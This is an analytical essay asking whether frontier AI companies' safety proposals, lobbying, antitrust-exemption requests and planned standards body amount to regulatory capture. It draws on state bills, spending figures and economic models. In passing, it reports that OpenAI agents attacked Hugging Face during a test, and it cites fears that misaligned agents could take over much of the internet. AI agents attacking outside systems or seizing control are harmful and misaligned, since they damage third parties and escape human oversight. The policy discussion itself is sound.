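A size threshold shifts the heaviest burden, relative to revenue, to medium-sized challengers just above it. If the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, the line California's SB 53 uses for its "large" developers, the smaller firm pays nothing and a firm with $510 million pays about 2 percent. No covered firm pays a larger share than the $10 million compliance cost divided by the $500 million threshold, or 2 percent. But a firm that grows from $499 million to $509 million gains $10 million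 in revenue and owes $10 million in new costs. Legislators could soften this jump by phasing the duties in.

The $10 million figure is only an illustration, and some proposals could cost far more. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, another opinion article, published in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an outside evaluator.

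| Annual revenue | $10 million cost, no threshold | $10 million cost, $500 million threshold | $200 million cost, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The price one rich company agreed to pay is a poor estimate of what a law would cost everyone else, and a developer with fewer models could probably buy much less. But the last column shows that a threshold high enough for a law requiring paperwork may be much too low for one requiring permanent outside evaluators. Legislators would need a $10 billion threshold to hold the burden at 2 percent when compliance costs $200 million.

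Most startups fall below SB 53's threshold for computing power, so the law doesn't apply to them. A small company that crosses it has some duties, but not the extra ones for large developers, whose revenue exceeds a second threshold. The computing threshold will probably cover more small firms over time, because computation tends to get cheaper. A large company can't avoid the revenue threshold by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts too.

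Under a law like SB 53, a firm doesn't have to reach the threshold to operate. Critics sometimes misread thresholds as a minimum that firms must meet. Townhall, for example, warns that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". The warning makes more sense for a startup that is about to cross the threshold, which is also when it begins to compete seriously with Anthropic.

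Not all safety rules have fixed costs. An order to delay a model's release costs the developer whatever the model would have earned in the meantime, so a company with more customers loses more. Claim 1 therefore holds for audits, frameworks and testing teams but not for compulsory delays. Claim 2 holds for new companies only if the threshold is low or there is none.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Under Stigler's theory, OpenAI and Anthropic would want the state to suppress these models because they are substitutes for the companies' paid services.

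Some safety rules would burden open-weight developers heavily even if compliance cost no money. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, under which a government agency could block or pull a model that posed unacceptable risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers can obey such an order by switching the model off, but a developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall the copies. A law that never mentions open weights could therefore make it impossible to publish a highly capable model.

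The American Conservative criticizes Amodei for leaving open-source models out of his September essay although they may be the greatest long-term threat to his company. Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. Meta is large enough to pay for any audit that Anthropic can, so the harm to its open models would come from how it distributes them.

Strict rules also have a good safety rationale, because nobody can withdraw a published model. Both a self-interested incumbent and a regulator worried about catastrophe might restrict open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. Only the incumbent would have a reason to restrict models that are merely cheap and good, since it loses customers to those too. Anthropic's framework places its duties on the developers of the most capable models, so it would exempt open-weight rivals that stay well behind the frontier. That somewhat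 weakens the charge that safety rules protect the largest developers, though a rival that caught up would lose the exemption.

### What the companies have asked for

The largest developers have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei asked the same subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime and for funding for research on how to measure AI systems.

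The requests became more detailed in 2026. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions could. Anthropic's published framework would require qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei compared these tests to the inspections aircraft must pass.

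OpenAI produced its own blueprint, which proposed a stronger CAISI, evaluations for severe risks and transparency reports that outsiders could compare. In an annotated critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objected that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list, although they have to be introduced in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. The order matters to competitors because if developers must pass an evaluation before any public body or independent laboratory can run it, only those with large testing teams of their own will be ready.

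On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted most of the recent accusations. He argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

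The sequel followed on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out the law he wants, which would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones:

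- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
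- A qualified agency would set levels of capability above which it could block a model unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power.

Some of Amodei's other conditions fit poorly with the charge of capture. Townhall had complained in September that he did not mention product liability. In November he wrote that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, and that states should be able to require more than federal law does.

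Supporting the four claims requires at least one rule that turned out as the companies wished, because a company can ask for a rule without shaping it. The enacted laws give mixed evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI raised concerns about it, so the largest developers did not act together. Congress has passed nothing like the November proposals.

The meaning of a developer's support for a bill also depends on what the bill offers. A developer that backed SB 813, California's proposal for private certification, would be backing a defence in lawsuits as well as a set of tests. If certification is expensive, only large developers will get that defence. Support for AB 1405 would be much weaker evidence of capture, because its duties fall on AI auditors and would affect developers only through higher audit fees.

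### Slowing down together

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, replied to the September essay with a second accusation. In a post that Townhall quotes, he told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Competitors in a cartel agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or restricting output. This would go beyond an entry barrier, and it resembles the official price control that Stigler thought industries wanted.

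Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a company might promise to restrain itself and then ask the state to make its rivals do the same, because restraint puts it at a disadvantage until the state imposes it on everyone. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Il Foglio adds that the Baptist and the bootlegger were different people in Yandle's story, whereas Amodei is both.

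A leading developer that delays its next model can keep its lead if a rule makes its rival wait too. Suppose the leader finishes a model every six months, and its rival finishes an equivalent one three months later. If only the leader waits three months before starting its next model, both companies finish their next models nine months after the leader's last one, and the lead is gone. If both have to wait, the leader finishes at nine months and the rival at twelve, so the leader stays three months ahead. A third company not covered by the rule would gain on both.

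Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also argues, Diario TI reports, that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His preference for universal rules therefore fits both commercial self-interest and an honest fear of an accident.

US antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that plaintiffs or prosecutors could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The companies could not count on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society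 argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Under US antitrust law, companies may campaign together for a law that limits competition, but they may not simply agree on the limits among themselves. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt truckers, the same rivalry that Stigler later studied. It held that the Sherman Act did not apply to attempts to influence legislation.

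This weakens an argument in Townhall, which treats a passage by Amodei as the strongest evidence for Sacks. Amodei wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the US government would "mediate or at least enable" the companies' discussions. Any competent lawyer would give that advice even to a company with an honest safety plan. The passage shows that Amodei knew the legal risk, but not why he wanted the discussions.

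The wider request for an exemption deserves more suspicion, and accounts of its scope differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety work, and reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest firms. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver to share test methods or warn one another about attacks would do little harm to competition, but one that covered the timing of new models would let the companies coordinate on one of the main things they compete on.

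It is unclear how much of an antitrust exemption AI developers need. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. One of these is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Holland & Knight says gives only partial protection.

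Companies do have some reason to be unsure of the antitrust rules on collaboration. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that in December 2024 federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described legally safe forms of cooperation. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral wrote. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

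Courts may have to decide when coordination to slow AI violates antitrust law. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Altman had said his company would not wait for one. To win, the consumers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, but executives who publicly praise the same idea may each be acting independently.

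### The planned standards body

While the companies were asking for legislation, three of them were also planning to set standards themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, to pay for skilled staff and computing power.

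Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. Two weeks later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

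The comparison between the AI body and FINRA fails because the AI body, as reported, would lack similar outside oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, so a broker who thinks larger rivals wrote an unfair rule can appeal to someone outside the industry. A small AI developer would have no comparable recourse.

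Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. In a blog post quoted by CNA, he wrote that everyone agrees guardrails are needed, and that the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial reason to object because Cohere competes with these developers, but his question about who takes part is fair. aicentral warns more specifically that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

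For now, a voluntary certification body could not keep anyone out of the market. It could do so if a statute accepted only its certificates, or if large customers and insurers refused to deal with developers who lacked them. Even a free test could then keep competitors out, because incumbents would control it. Exempting developers below a size threshold would not help a challenger that had grown large enough to need the certificate.

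### Whether the rules bind the companies that want them

Defenders of the proposals reply that the rules would most restrict the companies backing them. An agency that could block the most capable models would regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first. The waiting period would apply to companies with much more capable models and leave startups unaffected.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without a law requiring it to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date and that Anthropic decides when to resume. The blog also quotes better evidence, a warning in the company's October share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so the warning is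 more credible than a blog post by the chief executive. It also supports Il Foglio's point, because a company that expects to fall behind by acting alone has a commercial reason to want rules that bind its rivals too.

The argument about motives has not settled much. Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that they and Sacks disagree about the nature of the technology. He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but thinks the company is hypocritical to keep building the technology they fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but likewise does not want it left to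 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf's approach is more useful because, under the two-part definition of capture, an executive's sincerity does not determine whether the rule they obtain helps or harms the public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) relies almost entirely on interests and personal connections to argue that the five November principles are self-serving, so it gives little evidence about whether a law based on them would be bad.

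### Where Stigler's theory makes a different prediction

Both Stigler's theory and a public-interest account predict that large developers might support safety rules, so their support does not show which is right. The details of the rules are better evidence.

| Part of the rule | What Stigler's theory predicts | What a public-interest account predicts | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developers | Covered, unless they have the political strength to win an exemption | Exempt while their models pose little risk | SB 53 spares them its heaviest duties; Anthropic would cover frontier companies only |
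| Weaker open-weight models | Restricted, because they take customers | Left alone | Anthropic's framework targets the most capable models |
| Liability for harm | Official approval protects approved firms from lawsuits | Developers remain liable | Amodei would keep liability; SB 813 would give certified developers a defence |
| Joint action | Covers the pace of commercial progress, with immunity from antitrust law | Limited to safety and supervised from outside | Companies have sought an exemption; reports differ on how broad |
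| Standards body | Incumbents control the tests and who takes part | Independent of the firms it tests | Three incumbents are planning it, reportedly without government oversight |

The first row is weaker evidence against Stigler's theory than it looks, because he expected politics to favour small firms and an exemption for startups is compatible with that. Since the challengers that matter to an incumbent are those close behind it, a better test would be whether Anthropic or OpenAI supported or opposed a threshold high enough to exempt their nearest rivals. A regulator concerned only with risk would cover those rivals if their models were dangerous, so this test works only when the rivals' models are clearly less capable.

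A company that wanted to keep out competitors would prefer to pay a fixed price for approval and then be safe from lawsuits, since this arrangement most helps companies with large revenue. Amodei's November position on liability goes against this prediction. The antitrust exemption and the standards body fit Stigler's theory better, because both would give incumbents power over competition that a safety rule doesn't obviously need. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the arrangements the companies want to run together than against the legislation they have requested.

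### Whether the public would lose

Most of the critics assume the final claim, which is the hardest to establish. A law that slows new models and reduces the number of competitors could raise prices, limit choice and delay medical discoveries. These losses must be weighed against any harm the law prevents. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast.

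Suppose a rule costs the public $20 billion a year through weaker competition and guards against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. To break even, it must lower the yearly chance of the disaster by ten percentage points (20/200). Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent will think the rule uses safety as an excuse to protect a cartel, while someone who puts it at 30 percent may think the rule is worth the cost even if Anthropic profits from it. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Clark is about this probability, which no study of lobbying could settle.

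Even a rule that passes this test could be weakly captured, if the companies' influence left the public worse off than it would otherwise have been. To show this, a critic has to describe the better rule. It might have the same tests but phase in duties gradually, or create a standards body whose decisions a small developer could appeal. The blogger thezvi would want a stricter rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up for the industry "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rules that are too weak are a greater danger to the public than rules that keep competitors out.

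## Lobbying to weaken, delay or block AI safety rules

Large developers have also worked against safety rules, which can lead to corrosive capture, the kind that weakens, delays or blocks regulation. Carpenter and Moss judge the weakening against what the legislature intended or what would serve the public interest. Capture of this kind can happen while officials write, apply or enforce a rule. The firms benefit because they pay less to comply, whether or not they have fewer competitors.

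### Why firms would pay for less regulation

The theory of entry barriers predicts that large developers will ask for strict rules, while corrosive capture predicts that they will pay to avoid them. Both predictions come from comparing what a rule costs a developer with the extra profit it earns because the rule holds back competitors. The developer gains from the rule if the extra profit is larger than the cost and loses if it is smaller.

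Size thresholds make large developers more likely to oppose a rule. A rule that exempts smaller firms holds back few of them, so a large developer bears the cost of complying and gains little from the burden on rivals (G is close to zero). The few developers covered are also a small group, so Olson's free-rider problem is weak and they can organize against the rule more easily.

Firms also find it easier to agree on having fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss point out that deregulation can lower costs for a whole industry, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. The best-known recent case is finance, which ProMarket describes as generally having asked for less regulation.

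Posner thinks "capture" is the wrong word when a firm weakens a regulator, because the firm has not taken control of it. Moss and Carpenter accept his description of how regulation has changed but still call this capture. Their broader definition is more useful here because the public can lose as much from a missing protection as from a harmful rule.

Experts on AI policy have worried more about weak rules than strict ones. In most of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024, interviewees raised the concern that industry would bring about weak regulation or none. They cited attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and to raise its computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Even so, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

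### What the companies spend

US law requires companies to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. The table shows these figures for six companies, along with election spending by the two main networks of AI-funded political committees.

| Spender | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.75 million (January–September) |
| Anthropic | $0.72 million | $3.1 million | $5.64 million (January–September) |
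| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.9 million or $6 million | $6.04 million (January–September) |
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $13 million (first and third quarters only) |
| Alphabet | About $14.8 million | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | About $6.5 million (January–June) |
| Microsoft | About $10.3 million | $9.4 million or $10.1 million | About $5 million (January–June) |
| Leading the Future and Public First, on opposite sides | – | – | About $59.2 million on the midterm elections |

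Three companies have two lobbying totals for 2025 because published counts disagree. The lower totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The higher totals for Alphabet and Microsoft come from a Raw Story report on an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2024 figures for those two companies are calculated from the percentage changes in the same article. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026).

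The half-year figures for 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic and the running total for Nvidia. Meta's figure is the sum of the $7.1 million that Tech Oversight (2026) lists for the first quarter and the $5.9 million that Gold (2026) reports for the third in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

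Lobbying spending has grown fastest among the AI specialists, though they started from very little. Anthropic spent nearly eight times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024, and Nvidia more than nine times as much. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both still spent far less than the big technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

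Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the six companies in the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One (2026) counted 324 in the second. That is about three lobbyists for every five of the 535 voting members of Congress.

Comparisons between companies are rough because the law allows more than one accounting method. Infobae notes that Nvidia used a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying statute. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' combined third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, but the filings Infobae lists add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes this gap to the accounting methods, but they would not explain why the filings add up to less than POGO's total. Both counts show a steep rise, 61 percent in a year according to POGO.

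Digital companies and their associations have also increased their lobbying spending in Brussels. They declared €151 million a year in the EU's Transparency Register, up from €113 million in 2023, according to an October 2025 tally by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Meta declared the most of any company, at €10 million.

None of these totals measures lobbying against AI safety rules. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that large technology firms also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. Companies that specialise in AI lobby on a range of issues too. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covers children's online safety, export controls and a bill that would make data centres pay electricity costs that households now bear. OpenAI's covers cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and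 antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including work on subsidies, chips and government contracts. US filings list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took, so the filings don't separate money spent supporting audits from money spent trying to remove them.

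Some AI companies favour more oversight, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This undercuts a claim POGO quotes from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours lighter AI regulation, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First, a network that favours stricter regulation, followed some months later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money did not go to election campaigns.

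On election day, Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) summarised an Intercept investigation into both networks. Together, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election. Much of the later money went to districts fairly safe for one party, and only about 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races.

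Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry, gives a much larger figure of more than $190 million. The figure covers contributions from a wider group of technology companies to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It does not measure what these two networks spent.

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Spending for and against him totaled $21.3 million.

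A hostile campaign against one legislator could also influence others. Carpenter and Moss describe models of capture in which officials want to serve the public but fear political retaliation from industry. Suppose a legislator values passing a safety bill at 5 and keeping the seat at 100. If a hostile campaign would lower the chance of re-election by more than five percentage points, the expected loss outweighs the value of the bill. If other legislators expect the same treatment, one expensive race could discourage many bills, regardless of who wins it.

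The spending may deter legislators less if voters resent it. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI political committees. People do not always vote as they tell pollsters, but The Intercept also linked the fall in spending to growing public opposition. Bores had wealthy supporters too, so a legislator watching his race could have concluded that sponsoring a safety bill attracts allies as well as opponents.

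### How two state bills changed

The histories of individual bills can come closer than spending totals to showing what companies obtained by lobbying. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, led to the weaker SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments, which they enacted in March 2026.

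| Change | Who asked for it | Public reason | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024: no penalties for unsafe practices before harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Best practices were too unsettled to enforce in advance | Punishment of carelessness before a disaster |
| SB 1047, August 2024: no new Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | A new agency might impose badly designed rules | A specialised regulator |
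| SB 1047, August 2024: no statements to the state under penalty of perjury | Startups and other critics | Developers might face prosecution for honest mistakes | A criminal deterrent to false statements |
| SB 1047, September 2024: veto | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors, among others | The bill judged models by size and cost, not by how people used them | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, a duty to be able to shut them down, and yearly audits |
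| SB 53, September 2025: no outside audits from 2030 | Unclear | Unclear | Independent checks on developers' claims |
| RAISE Act: no ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Hochul, after industry groups had lobbied her | Consistency with California | A legal limit on release |
| RAISE Act: maximum penalties cut from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations | As above | As above | Most of the financial deterrent |
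| RAISE Act: coverage depends on revenue above $500 million instead of training costs above $100 million | As above | As above | Coverage of smaller companies with very capable models |

The first change to SB 1047 may have mattered most. Penalties after a disaster deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend at most $1 billion on precautions. Penalties for careless testing could have made up some of the difference.

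In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that the field was too young to have the established practices officials would need to judge a company's precautions in advance, and that the law should concentrate on deterring actual harm. This was a serious argument, since punishing companies for skipping a useless test would not have made anyone safer. But it weakens as testing improves, and a law could have started with modest duties and added to them. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

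The August concessions did not satisfy the bill's other opponents. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a California law could slow innovation and drive companies out of the state. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, which makes it harder to tell how much the companies influenced the veto.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That reason looks weaker because a year later he signed SB 53, which also has size thresholds. One can reconcile the two decisions, since a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires transparency. But that defence suggests he objected more to the burden of SB 1047 than to its threshold.

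The lack of required audits in SB 53 is plausibly a loss to the public. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which recommended transparency backed by third-party verification. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, which would have given competent auditors more than four years to emerge. Legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote, and it is unclear who asked them to.

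The clearest loss in New York was in the penalties. A developer might save $10 million by skipping required safety work. Under the bill as passed, a first penalty could have wiped out that saving. Under the amended law, the developer would keep $9 million after paying the maximum first penalty, unless the state found several violations or bad publicity drove customers away.

Hochul's reason, consistency with California, has some merit because one set of documents can then satisfy both states. It explains the revenue threshold better than the penalties, since a company can prepare a single safety framework whatever the fine for failing to follow it. The amended law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. New York is therefore better off with the law than with none, so any capture here was weak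 on Carpenter and Moss's scale.

### Overriding the states

A company can avoid lobbying state by state if the federal government invalidates state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Carpenter and Moss describe it as a favourite tool of deregulation under President George W. Bush. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Such pre-emption is corrosive when the federal government removes state protections without replacing them with adequate federal ones.

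In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. Minkin (2025), writing for Issue One, says the big technology companies heavily backed the ban. Eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first half of that year. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The companies continued to oppose state rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents. In December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order fell short of the general ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected.

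The move from legislation to a presidential order affects the case for calling this capture. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation fits their definition less well when elected legislators approve it, because voters can punish those legislators. An order that officials carry out after legislators voted almost unanimously the other way has a weaker democratic basis, although voters also elected the president. The companies' support for the order doesn't prove that they caused it, since Trump had his own reasons to oppose regulation.

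The case for a single national law is stronger than the case for the House's 2025 ban on state AI regulation. Fifty different laws on the same models could multiply paperwork without making anyone safer, and a federal statute that replaced them with one adequate standard might serve the public well. The House's ban would have blocked state rules for ten years without setting a federal safety standard in their place.

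### Delay in Europe

Companies may find it easier to get a rule delayed than repealed, because legislators can delay a rule without giving it up. In the European Union, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, days before that deadline, and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

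In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. The European Commission's public reason for delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites reports that the Commission had uncritically taken up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force.

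The Commission has a reasonable case for the delay, because a company cannot sensibly follow a standard that does not exist yet. But job applicants and others assessed by high-risk systems must wait 16 months longer for protection, and companies that expect a second postponement have less reason to prepare. The Omnibus also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

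The delay to the EU AI Act has little effect on frontier AI because the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so the delay doesn't support critics' claim that frontier developers captured the EU's safety rules.

### Whether lobbying changes outcomes

Birhane and colleagues make the broadest charge. They listed 27 mechanisms through which companies could capture AI regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and evasion or disputed interpretation of existing law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

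This shows how often reporters describe such tactics, but not how often the tactics work. Reporters write about conflict and misconduct more than about routine meetings, so the articles are not a random sample of what companies do. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

Measuring the effect of lobbying is hard because companies choose which bills to lobby on. If they spend most on bills that are already in trouble, spending will correlate with defeat even if it has no effect. They may also spend most on bills that are almost certain to pass, which would make effective lobbying look useless. De Figueiredo and Richter's review *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014) treats this problem as central and argues for research designs that separate cause from correlation.

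Some studies with such designs have found large effects. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) examined how much lobbying increased universities' earmarks, which are federal grants that Congress directs to a named recipient. Lobbying paid off when it reached a politician who already controlled the money and had a reason to help. Each dollar of lobbying brought an estimated $11 to $17 when a university's senator sat on the appropriations committee, and $20 to $36 when its representative sat on the equivalent House committee. Universities with neither saw no statistically significant gain.

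Few people notice an earmarked grant to one university, and hardly anyone campaigns against it, whereas the safety bill SB 1047 attracted national news coverage and organised campaigns on both sides. The earmark results are therefore a better guide to quiet changes, such as a definition altered late in drafting, than to a public vote like the Senate's in July 2025.

Research on agency rules comes closer to safety regulation. Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft and must consider the public's comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes agencies then made. Agencies appeared to move their final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not what other groups wanted.

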